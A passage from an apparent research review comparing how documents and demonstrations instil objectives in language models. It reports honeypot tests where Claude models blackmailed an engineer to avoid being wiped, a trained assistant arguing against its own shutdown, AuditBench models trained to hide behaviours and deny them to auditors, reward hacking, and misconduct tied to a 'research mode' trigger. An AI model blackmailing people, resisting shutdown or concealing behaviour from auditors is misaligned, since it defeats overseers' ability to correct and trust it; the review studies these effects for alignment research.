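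Reading was also much less effective than practice. GLM-4.5-Air got nearly half of these cases wrong, even though its documents covered the held-out clauses as thoroughly as the other clauses. When asked how it would compare crews, one of the Charter-trained versions listed all seven criteria in the right order, including the weekly limit and deferrals. A model that could list a rule did not always apply it to a docket, much as Gemini 3 Flash could recall traits that it did not reliably show.

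### Taking the worked examples out of the documents

About half of the Charter documents contain worked examples, so some of the documents' effect may come from demonstration rather than description. To find out how much, Baines and colleagues removed the documents that the generator had been told to write as worked examples and replaced them with an equal amount of qualitative text.

The clearest figures come from a test on Gemma 3 12B that used qualitative documents, without worked examples, for every clause, followed by ambiguous demonstrations. With no Charter documents, the model chose the Charter's crew in 22% of conflicts. The usual documents raised this to 65%, but the qualitative ones only to 37%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the worked examples.

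Another version left out worked examples of only the two held-out clauses, then gave the model full Charter demonstrations of the other five. The gain on the held-out clauses shrank in both GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 3 27B, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper describes the gain as "reduced by a factor of 0.73" and 0.35, respectively. For GLM-4.5-Air, this could mean that either 25 or 9 of the original 34 points remained.

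Even the 37% may overstate what description alone can do. The team separated the documents by the instruction given to the generator, and that instruction allowed qualitative documents to include short illustrations with a crew or a figure. The qualitative memo on deferrals mentioned earlier contains one such hypothetical case, with numbers and an answer. If these cases are common in the corpus, removing them might lower the percentage further.

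For profit, by contrast, the qualitative documents worked almost as well as the usual ones. Gemma 3 12B chose the most profitable crew 69% of the time with no relevant documents, 81% after the usual profit documents, and 79% after the qualitative ones. A model that reads that clerks want to keep costs down can probably draw on a familiar idea without needing an example. The Charter is an arbitrary sequence of checks, and the model seems less able to carry it out after reading about it without seeing it applied. This contrast comes from one model and one training run for each set of documents, and the profit documents had little room to improve on the starting rate. But it fits the earlier suggestion about reward hacking, that documents connect a character with behaviour the model already knows more easily than they teach it new behaviour.

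### Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning

The Dispatch results described so far all come from supervised fine-tuning. The team also tried reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous dockets, with a reward that, like the demonstrations, did not favour either policy.

This experiment needed a model that could already reason in writing. The researchers therefore midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and added the resulting change in weights to Google's finished chat model, a method they call *grafting*:

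$$W_{\text{graft}}=W_{\text{chat}}+(W_{\text{midtrained}}-W_{\text{base}}).$$

In the full results, after supervised fine-tuning, the model grafted with Charter documents chose the Charter's crew in 40% of conflicts, compared with 20% for the control. (The main text reports a larger difference, of 34%.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model could reason before answering, the Charter documents had a moderate effect at the start, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced it.

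The model's written reasoning still drew on the documents. It often used Charter criteria to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

These results do not establish why reinforcement learning favoured profit. One plausible reason is that adding up a quote is easier than going through the Charter's checks without error. If both policies earn the same reward when carried out correctly, the easier one will earn it more often, so training will strengthen that policy. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this pressure because the model does not have to find the right answer itself.

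### A fictional version of Python

The same team invented a programming language called Python 4 to see whether these results extend beyond Dispatch. Its documents describe a successor to Python in which, among other changes, every line ends with two semicolons and list indices start at one instead of zero. The demonstrations were solutions to coding problems that showed four of the documented rules and left out four others. The omitted rules were capital letters for AND, OR and NOT, underscores in large numbers, a new meaning for negative indices, and a symbol for multiplying nested lists as matrices.

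In Dispatch, models shown demonstrations of five clauses still benefited somewhat from reading about the other two, but in Python 4, practice on part of the language made models use the rest of it less. The table gives the percentage of suitable test problems in which models used each group of rules. The amount of midtraining was proportional to model size, and about a tenth of the 256 or 1,024 fine-tuning examples were ordinary chats.

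| Model | Demonstrated rules, before | Demonstrated rules, after 1,024 examples | Other rules, before | Other rules, after 256 examples | Other rules, after 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16 | 83 | 48 | 25 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 88 | 60 | 59 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76 | 91 | 75 | 68 | 50 |

Models that had not read about Python 4 almost never used the missing rules, before or after practice, so the other models had learned them from the documents. The demonstrations then weakened what those models had learned, though not for every rule. GLM-4.5-Air's use of capital AND and OR fell from 65% to 22%, but its use of underscores in large numbers rose slightly, from 57% to 63%.

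The reward-model replication found a similar loss after fine-tuning Llama on high-scoring answers alone, and suggested that some of those answers may have shown the model ignoring held-out biases. That explanation does not work for at least two of the Python 4 rules. The Python 4 demonstrations included only solutions that ran without warnings, and the interpreter warns about a lower-case "and" or a large number without underscores, so the demonstrations could not have broken those two rules. The model may instead have learned that Python 4 code looks like the examples, with only four differences from ordinary Python.

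Reinforcement learning had a different effect. The researchers grafted the documents' effect onto the chat version of Gemma 4 31B, gave it 512 fine-tuning examples, and then rewarded it for correct solutions. Its use of the demonstrated rules climbed above 70%, while its use of the other rules also rose but levelled off at around 20%. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not clean, because the grafted model hardly used any of the rules at the start, so its use of them had little room to fall.

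In the same language, models became better at solving problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules. This was no evidence that they had learned to apply the rules, because nearly all the successful programs used workarounds, such as multiplying two matrices with ordinary loops over nested lists.

### Repeating an earlier experiment on six models

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from a May 2026 paper by Li, Wichers and colleagues that proposed midtraining models on a specification of their intended values. In one experiment, documents link a liking for cream cheese either to a concern for affordability or to pro-American values. The model then trains on examples that favour cream cheese, and researchers test whether it has acquired the broader value. The examples are the same in both cases and, like the ambiguous dockets, are consistent with either explanation.

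A model could become more pro-American just from reading pro-American documents, whatever it practised afterwards. The reproduction therefore included versions without the documents, without the cream cheese examples, and without either. If $T$ is the strength of the value, the quantity of interest is

$$I=T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{examples only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}.$$

It is zero if the effects of documents and examples simply add up, and positive if the documents make the examples push the model further towards the value than they would alone.

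The team calculated $I$ for two values in six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.199) but almost none for pro-American values (0.010). Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values (0.160) and none for affordability. The method doesn't explain why the models differ.

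A positive effect also doesn't always mean that the documents helped the examples teach a value. OLMo's effect for pro-American values was 0.092, yet the version given the pro-American documents was less pro-American after the cream cheese examples than without them. For the effect to be positive, the examples must have lowered the value even more in the version given no documents, so the documents only reduced the decline.

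The same calculation gives a stronger result for Dispatch. Before any demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew in 33% of conflicts if it had read the Charter documents and 16% if it had not. After ambiguous demonstrations, the figures were 90% and 37%. This makes $I = 90 - 37 - 33 + 16$, or 36 percentage points. Many answers were unreadable before the demonstrations taught the model the format, but excluding them raises $I$ to about 45 points. Documents and ambiguous examples can therefore have a larger effect together than their separate effects would add up to, though the cream cheese results suggest this is far from guaranteed.

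The reproduction also tested for harmful behaviour by AI agents, and these results were more favourable to documents. Qwen2.5-32B had a misalignment rate of 0.67 before either kind of training. Fine-tuning on good behaviour alone reduced the rate to 0.44, and adding midtraining on the specification beforehand reduced it to 0.06. Reversing 2% of the fine-tuning examples raised the rate to 0.31 with the documents and 0.65 without them. With 20% of the examples reversed, the rate was back at 0.67 even with the documents. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

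In this experiment, the good examples outnumbered the bad ones by 49 to 1, so the argument from Bayes' rule that made the Dispatch result less surprising doesn't apply. A model choosing between two policies should have stayed with the good one. Some of the increase may come from the wider effects of training on harmful answers, as seen in emergent misalignment.

The original paper presented midtrained models as more robust to such examples. Baines and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to where the curve for midtrained models starts in the original paper's graph. It starts at about 0.50 with no bad examples, but the same paper elsewhere reports 0.05 for that condition. The lower figure agrees with the reproduction and with the released model, which scored 0.03 when the team retested it. A curve that starts near the model's original misalignment rate has little room to rise as researchers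 add bad examples.

### How far the results extend

Because most conditions had a single training run, small differences between them are unreliable. Baines and colleagues repeated the final fine-tuning stage several times for Gemma 3 12B, but did not repeat the midtraining because it was too expensive. Their own experiments used only the Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.5 families. The large effect of the 164 examples is more reliable, because it appeared in three models and with several amounts of midtraining.

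The results may also not carry over from Dispatch to less artificial objectives. An objective such as honesty affects many kinds of action and is connected to much of what a model learned in pretraining, so it might be easier to describe than a made-up rulebook, or harder to dislodge. The team also acknowledges that companies may have better ways of writing the documents, and cites more favourable results from Anthropic.

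The models received less general training than a company would give them. It used about a tenth of the tokens in the full pipeline for OLMo 3, an open model, and left out later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. More training of this kind would not necessarily erase what a model has learned from documents. The effect Tice and colleagues found persisted through standard post-training, though that training did not include examples chosen to contradict the documents.

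## Does the content of the training text matter more than its format?

Changing the content of training examples can greatly improve a model's behavior, even when their format stays the same. Format mainly affects whether a model learns facts about the values its developers intend it to have. But the largest experiments changed several things about the content at once, so it is unclear which change improved the model's behavior.

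### Four kinds of training text

A training text's content can describe an objective or demonstrate it, and its format can be a document or a chat. Researchers often treat documents as descriptions and chats as demonstrations, but all four combinations are possible, as in these examples about honesty.

| | Document | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An article explains that a certain AI puts honesty above flattery. | A user asks what the assistant values, and it replies that it puts honesty above flattery. |
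| Demonstration | In a story, an AI tells its owner that her business plan will fail. | A user hopes for praise of a business plan, and the assistant points out the flaw in it. |

The auditor's post about the Charter is a description in a document, and the night-shift ledger line is a demonstration in a chat. An experiment comparing texts like these would change both content and format, so either could explain the result. Baines and colleagues changed only the content when they removed the worked examples from their Charter documents. To change only the format, a researcher can turn a document into a chat in which the assistant gives the same information.

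A training chat in which an assistant says it values honesty both describes the assistant and demonstrates an answer. A model could learn to give that answer without becoming more honest.

### Examples with more ethical reasoning

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's attempt to fix a failure in its own models. In one fictional test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that the man in charge of wiping it is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such *honeypots*, situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The other two involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

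The team first had Claude respond to tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these transcripts, which totaled 30 million tokens, reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15%, even though every transcript showed Claude behaving well in a situation very similar to the test. Selecting transcripts with the network that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning was even less effective.

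Next, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when they generated the responses, then deleted them before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% when they used 85 million tokens. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain it.

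Both kinds of transcript were in chat format, and the assistant behaved well in both, but it said more about ethics in those generated with the added instructions. In one transcript generated without them, an AI that assesses damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a competitor. It mostly discusses the safety of the boats, then refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a transcript generated with the instructions, an AI lists its obligations, notes that altering performance data would be falsification, and decides to object openly to an unfair measure of its work. Since the first AI also gives an ethical reason, the experiment compares a little ethical reasoning with a lot.

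Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their experiment did not isolate the reasons. The technical account says that the team generated new responses with added instructions, so these could also have differed from the originals in length, tone, thoroughness and judgement. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, instead says that the team rewrote the responses to include deliberation about values, which would have been a clean comparison if the rewriting had changed nothing else.

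In another variant, the team put an instruction to stop at nothing before highly aligned responses during training, and this reduced misconduct further. This suggests that reasons may not be the whole explanation. The responses may have taught more because they now showed good conduct under pressure to behave badly.

Anthropic was also assessing its own models, largely with tests it had designed. Nobody outside the company can repeat the training on Claude, though others can test the general idea on open models.

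### Are the reasons descriptions inside demonstrations?

The transcript about performance data demonstrates good conduct and also contains a first-person description of the character behind it. The deleted instructions included statements that the model was "deeply opposed to deception" and should operate transparently within established rules. In the transcript, the assistant states both points as facts about itself before it decides what to do, so their content remains in the training text.

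However, giving reasons is also a behaviour. A model trained on reasons practises thinking through a dilemma before it acts, and this habit could improve its decisions even if it has learned nothing about its own values. After one version of the training, Claude considered five options in the Kyle scenario, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the shutdown. Either this habit or learning about its own values could explain that response.

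*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a simpler version of this comparison. The researchers taught the small model Qwen3-4B to put its final answers in a box by fine-tuning it on maths problems with boxed answers. They then asked it for things like gift ideas and technical instructions to see whether it boxed those answers too.

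| Training responses | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| Boxed solutions with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers | 94.5% |
| The same, but without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Boxed solutions with a neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The added sentence describes a policy but gives no reason for it. From the examples alone, the model mostly learned to box answers to maths problems, while the description stated that the habit applied everywhere. The third row suggests that the model did not have to practise producing the box. Once it had learned to write the sentence, it tended to act consistently with it. Inserting the sentence at the start of a response also made the model more likely to box its answer.

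The effect persisted when the sentence's position varied among the first five sentences of the response. But a final answer normally comes last, so the sentence would usually still have come before it. The result therefore leaves open whether the model had learned a general policy or had learned to write itself a reminder before answering.

The neutral sentence's effect is harder to explain, because the sentence is not about boxes but still produced about three-fifths of the improvement. Other irrelevant sentences did less, with rates as low as 21.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for any of this. The Claude experiments had no comparable control, such as responses with as much deliberation about a topic other than ethics.

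Two further experiments used Qwen3.5-4B and traits closer to objectives: concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. The researchers compared ordinary responses that expressed the trait with versions that explained it more fully and versions that replaced the explanation with practical considerations. Fuller explanations produced the strongest resistance to shutdown in 36 simulated conversations. In one, a university help-desk assistant kept recommending that it stay in use, although the user only wanted a short incident note.

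These experiments suggest that it matters what the reasons are about, since practical arguments for the same recommendation taught the trait less well. But they too lack a comparison between responses with reasons and responses without them. In the third set of responses about shutdown, the assistant no longer has a personal stake in continuing, but it still argues for staying on and mentions the work that would be lost.

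### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* consists of chats in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma. The assistant gives advice in line with Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing aims. The dataset contains no honeypots. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated systems to respond to attacks without waiting for human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit, says that the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests quicker forms of approval.

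Training on 3 million tokens of such chats reduced misconduct in the honeypots to about 1%, roughly the same rate as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on the honeypots seemed to generalise less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two production models differ in many other ways, so the automated assessment is better evidence.

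The chats in this dataset demonstrate how to give advice, but they do not show an AI refusing to blackmail anyone. For the honeypots they work more like descriptions, because they explain why people should keep control of important decisions, and the model has to apply this to itself. The gain is therefore some evidence that principles can carry over from one kind of situation to another.

The team also tested which steps in making the dataset mattered. Claude wrote a scenario, improved the user's message, answered it with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt, then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Without the improvements to users' messages, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, close to the original 22%.

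This result counts against a simple version of the claim about reasons. The unrevised answers came from a model with the constitution in its prompt, much as the best honeypot responses came from a model with ethical instructions in its prompt. That method reduced the rate to 3% with honeypots but had little effect here. The last rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice or the writing, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test these separately.

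De la Fuente and Conmy found that the choice of rewriter can affect the results of training. They gave the same first drafts to GPT-4.1 and to Qwen3.5-4B, the model they were going to train, and asked both to make the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's versions taught both traits more strongly, while Qwen's versions lowered its score less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both sets of responses contained explicit reasons, so the presence of reasons cannot explain the difference.

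### The same information as documents and as chats

Kutasov and colleagues tested format more directly. They took several sets of documents about Claude's values, some presented as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others as observations of what it is like. For each document, Claude wrote a question that a lightly reworded version of the document could answer. The team then trained separate models on the original documents and on chats made from these questions and answers.

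Each document version did better than its chat version on tests of whether the model could recall the constitution without inventing parts of it. On open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour, the documents were only slightly ahead. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats how an assistant uses those facts. If a chat contains an unfamiliar claim, the model might learn that assistants make things up on that subject.

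They present this as agreeing with Slocum and colleagues, whose full results are less favourable to documents. That team also tried to implant false facts with chats. In one chat, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking temperatures, and the assistant insists on 450°F for cakes. Chats were less effective than documents when only the assistant's words counted toward the loss, but equally effective when the user's words counted too.

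The disadvantage was therefore not inherent in the chat format. It is unclear why the user's words should matter, since the false temperature in this example appears only in the reply. Kutasov and colleagues do not report which words in their chats counted in training, so a similar choice might explain some of the gap they found.

Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary document types instilled false beliefs better than plain explanatory text with the same total number of tokens. But making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them state the claim directly and consistently. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent. In the animal welfare documents described earlier, however, trusted institutions seemed especially effective. Perhaps an institution's support matters more for a value than for a factual claim such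 as an oven temperature, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell.

### The constitution in articles and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether documents about the constitution change how a model behaves as well as what it recalls. They trained base models on such documents, then on a small set of general chats, and tested them for blackmail. A large collection that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, models trained on more text did better, and the improvement had not levelled off at 350 million tokens.

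These documents combine description with demonstration. The instructions for generating them allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations, provided that Claude's words agreed with the constitution, and the stories show AIs acting well. The documents vary in style, from podcast transcripts to essays like those a student might write about their country's constitution. The fall of 46 percentage points is therefore the combined effect of principles, examples and variety.

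Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and used blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised what they had read. But models trained on more text tended to do better on all these tests, so the correlation does not show that knowing the constitution caused the good behaviour.

The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think. The difference persisted after training on chats that followed the constitution, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had apparently not fully identified with the character in the documents. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think it was falling back on expectations about AIs learned from fiction, which is why they tried training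 on stories.

Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism, so they both demonstrated conduct and described the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this psychological theme was necessary or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

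Tice and colleagues added well-behaved AI systems to 5,219 works of public-domain fiction and found no benefit from using them in pretraining, but their documents about AIs in situations like the test questions worked well. Both sets of texts contain demonstrations in document form, so this format alone does not predict success. The works of fiction averaged nearly 170,000 tokens each, and the AI was often a minor character. Anthropic's stories averaged about 2,500 tokens. Tice and colleagues note that their successful documents were also much denser in information about how an AI should behave.

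The choice of character may also matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning an assistant on 6,000 stories about humans, some with helpful, polite characters and others with sarcastic or dismissive ones. The assistant took on behaviour and preferences mainly from the characters that resembled it. A heroic robot with a minor part in a novel might have little effect on an assistant, even if the robot behaves perfectly.

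Demonstrations of bad behaviour can even make a model behave better if the document explains them in the right way. For an experiment with the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Super, O'Brien, Young and colleagues wrote documents in which AIs misbehave in a special research mode, marked by an invented word new to the model's vocabulary (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026). In one document, a user reports jaw pain and heaviness in the left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher's note adds that outside this mode the AI would have sent the user to a doctor at once.

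The team then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the invented word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%, respectively. The documents had apparently taught the model to associate the bad advice with the research mode rather than with its ordinary role. Documents about other kinds of misconduct also helped, so the effect did not depend solely on a match between the topic of the documents and that of the advice.

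This result was sensitive to the details of training and did not carry over reliably to versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A plain system prompt telling the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning worked better overall and required no special documents. Still, the documents mostly showed bad conduct, and what they said about that conduct seems to have determined its effect.

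### Adding tools and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also modified chat tasks used in reinforcement learning, most of which contained a harmful request. They added descriptions of tools that the model did not need and made the system prompts longer and more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Mixing in these tasks produced a small but significant improvement in how quickly models learned to resist honeypots. The improvement may not be due to format alone, because some of the new system prompts also changed the moral content of the tasks by describing circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable.

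The team then tested whether the benefits of the earlier training would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One trained only on general chats and agent tasks. The other three first trained on the constitution documents, and then each trained on a different dataset: the same general data, high-quality examples of harmless conduct, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

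The versions that began with better conduct kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well. This training also improved the models' recall of the constitution, but not their open-ended answers about values. Since the rewards favoured the same kind of conduct as the documents, this was a mild test of whether the effects would last. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encouraged it.

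## Do the two routes leave objectives that differ in durability or visibility?

In the one large experiment that used both routes, investigators found hidden behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on demonstrations. The most likely reason is that documents also teach a model to talk about the behaviour. Much less is known about durability, because the main studies followed models trained on documents through later training but didn't compare them with models that had learned the same thing from demonstrations.

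### One hidden behaviour, two training sets

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B as practice targets for *alignment auditing*, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Each version plays PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company, and has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of these are habits rather than objectives. The closest to an objective is steering conversations so that users become attached to the model.

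For the document route, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts about how the behaviour appears. Claude 3.5 Haiku expanded this into 40,000 documents. For the demonstration route, a version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful played PRISM-4 in 3,000 short chats, some meant to bring out the behaviour and others to show its limits. The team added 3,000 ordinary chats so that the model being trained would act normally elsewhere.

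The two training sets differ in more ways than describing versus demonstrating. The documents report evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, so many of them probably narrate instances of it. In the chats, the Claude playing PRISM-4 had instructions to deny the behaviour and offer another explanation if a user noticed it, so the chats could also teach concealment. The prompt used to write the documents mentioned this denial too, but reading about a denial is different from practising it.

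### Training against confession

After this first stage, all the document-trained models frequently confessed their hidden behaviour in response to unrelated prompts. Most of the demonstration-trained models did not confess reliably. A model that confesses at once is a poor test of an auditor's skill, so the team trained every model not to confess.

An automated interrogator extracted confessions from Claude playing PRISM-4, sometimes by writing the opening words of its reply. Another model then rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. Half of the AuditBench models were trained on the rewritten replies by supervised fine-tuning. The other half were trained with *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. KTO raised the probability of the rewritten replies and also lowered that of the original confessions.

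The team put the effects of this stage in a second LoRA adapter and left the first one unchanged. The finished model has the weights

$$W = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{behaviour}} + \Delta_{\text{concealment}},$$

where $W_0$ is the original Llama. Both methods greatly reduced confessions, and KTO reduced them further. Document-trained models still confessed more often.

Both methods also used 1,000 of the chats that demonstrate the behaviour, to keep it from disappearing. Every document-trained model in the later audits had therefore been trained on demonstrations too, so AuditBench compares documents plus some demonstrations with demonstrations alone.

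### How often investigators found the behaviour

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment training, the easiest group. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on demonstration-trained models with KTO concealment training, the hardest group. These groups differ in both stages of training. When the concealment training is supervised for both types of model and the agent can only chat, the gap is much smaller, with success rates of 40.2% for document-trained models and about 34% for demonstration-trained models.

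The gap was widest with a tool that generated many opening passages and had the model continue them without any chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. Its success rate over all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the demonstration-trained ones.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism towards specific laws on AI. In a document-trained model with supervised concealment training, the agent discovered this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 15 of 16 with the raw-text tool. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4 can write another one without behaving as the report describes.

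Demonstrations can leave similar traces. Two of the models, one trained on documents and the other on demonstrations, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had these models write the *user's* side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, even though training on the demonstrations used only the assistant's words to compute the loss.

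### Knowledge, dose or a different objective

The best explanation for the pattern is that models trained on descriptions can recite what they read. This accounts for the early confessions and the success of the raw-text tool. It also fits the small gap in ordinary chat, where an investigator relies more on what the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues also attribute the extra confessions to the descriptions the models had read. A useful control would be a model trained on documents about some other company's AI. If raw-text prompts recovered the described behaviour from that model even though it never behaved that way, the tool would be detecting what the model had read.

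The two routes also differed in the amount of training. Both used one pass through the data with eight texts per update, so the document-trained models received about 5,000 updates and the demonstration-trained models 750, half of them on ordinary chats. A behaviour is easier to detect when the model shows it more often. The team checked that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, which is a low bar, but the audits did not control for differences in strength between the two routes.

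*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter test in advance for 13 smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed. Some models may therefore be hard to audit because there is little behaviour to find, and differences in how strongly the behaviours were trained in could account for much of the gap in ordinary chat.

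There is less reason to think that the two routes produced different objectives. KTO made models harder to audit than supervised concealment training did, although neither method touched the adapter that carried the behaviour. Visibility can therefore change a good deal while the implanted weights stay the same. (The KTO adapters also had twice the rank, according to *WaXup* (2026), so the two methods differed in capacity as well as in their loss.)

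Sources disagree about which group is hardest to audit. AuditBench's own audits had the least success on demonstrations with KTO, but *WaXup* calls documents with KTO the benchmark's most challenging setting. *WaXup*, like *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains models to report what fine-tuning has taught them. The hardest group may therefore depend on how the models are questioned.

Training can also leave visible marks unrelated to an objective. In the first release of the KTO models, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, and the models learned to add invented user replies to their own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The rate of invented replies in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

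### Do described values survive reasoning training?

In March 2026, OpenAI ran an experiment that reused the documents of Tice and colleagues. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask or amplify the effect of the documents.

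On multiple-choice questions similar to those the documents were based on, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and even smaller on questions from a textbook. During reinforcement learning, the scores of the model trained on the good documents stayed level or fell slightly. The effect of the documents therefore outlasted the reasoning training on material similar to them.

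On five of the seven chat tests, by contrast, the model with good documents and the model with bad documents scored about the same. The model with good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with bad documents did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both scored at least as well as the model with no documents on every test, which is hard to explain if the documents taught the values they depict. OpenAI's researchers suggest that reading either kind of document made alignment more prominent to the model.

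In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the documents' effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But the multiple-choice results suggest that how closely a test resembles the documents matters at least as much as the later training.

Later training can also bring out an effect that was barely visible before. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) included documents about an assistant's values in pretraining from the first token. At the end of pretraining, its model scored 52.1% on a test based on a constitution, against 49.3% for an ordinary model. This difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). Most of the eventual gap appeared only after fine-tuning that tied the values to the assistant. Adding documents in midtraining helped models that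 had been trained on them from the start, but did little for others.

### Which traits carry through later training?

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether training on documents can influence what a model retains from later training. They first trained Nemotron 3 Super on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a special research mode, which had an invented name. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned that name, and finally on risky advice. The documents still made the model less likely to give such advice outside the mode, so the association between misbehavior and the mode had survived the unrelated training.

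The team also rewrote the risky answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose and verse. Outside the research mode, the model gave less risky advice but still used these styles to some degree, so it had retained some of what it learned in that mode. This was a fairly easy test, because Nemotron could probably already write in all four styles and only had to select one.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful advice gave less consistent results. A model that had read about several kinds of misconduct behaved well outside the research mode in every run. With each corpus that covered only one kind, misconduct spread outside the mode in at least one run. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, that skill carried over to ordinary use. But adding formatting instructions to the test questions brought some of the misconduct back.

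The boundary depended on wording more than on meaning. Telling the model that it was in "sandbox mode" raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 38%, and "quarantine mode", which resembles the invented word, raised it to 51%. Neither phrase had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

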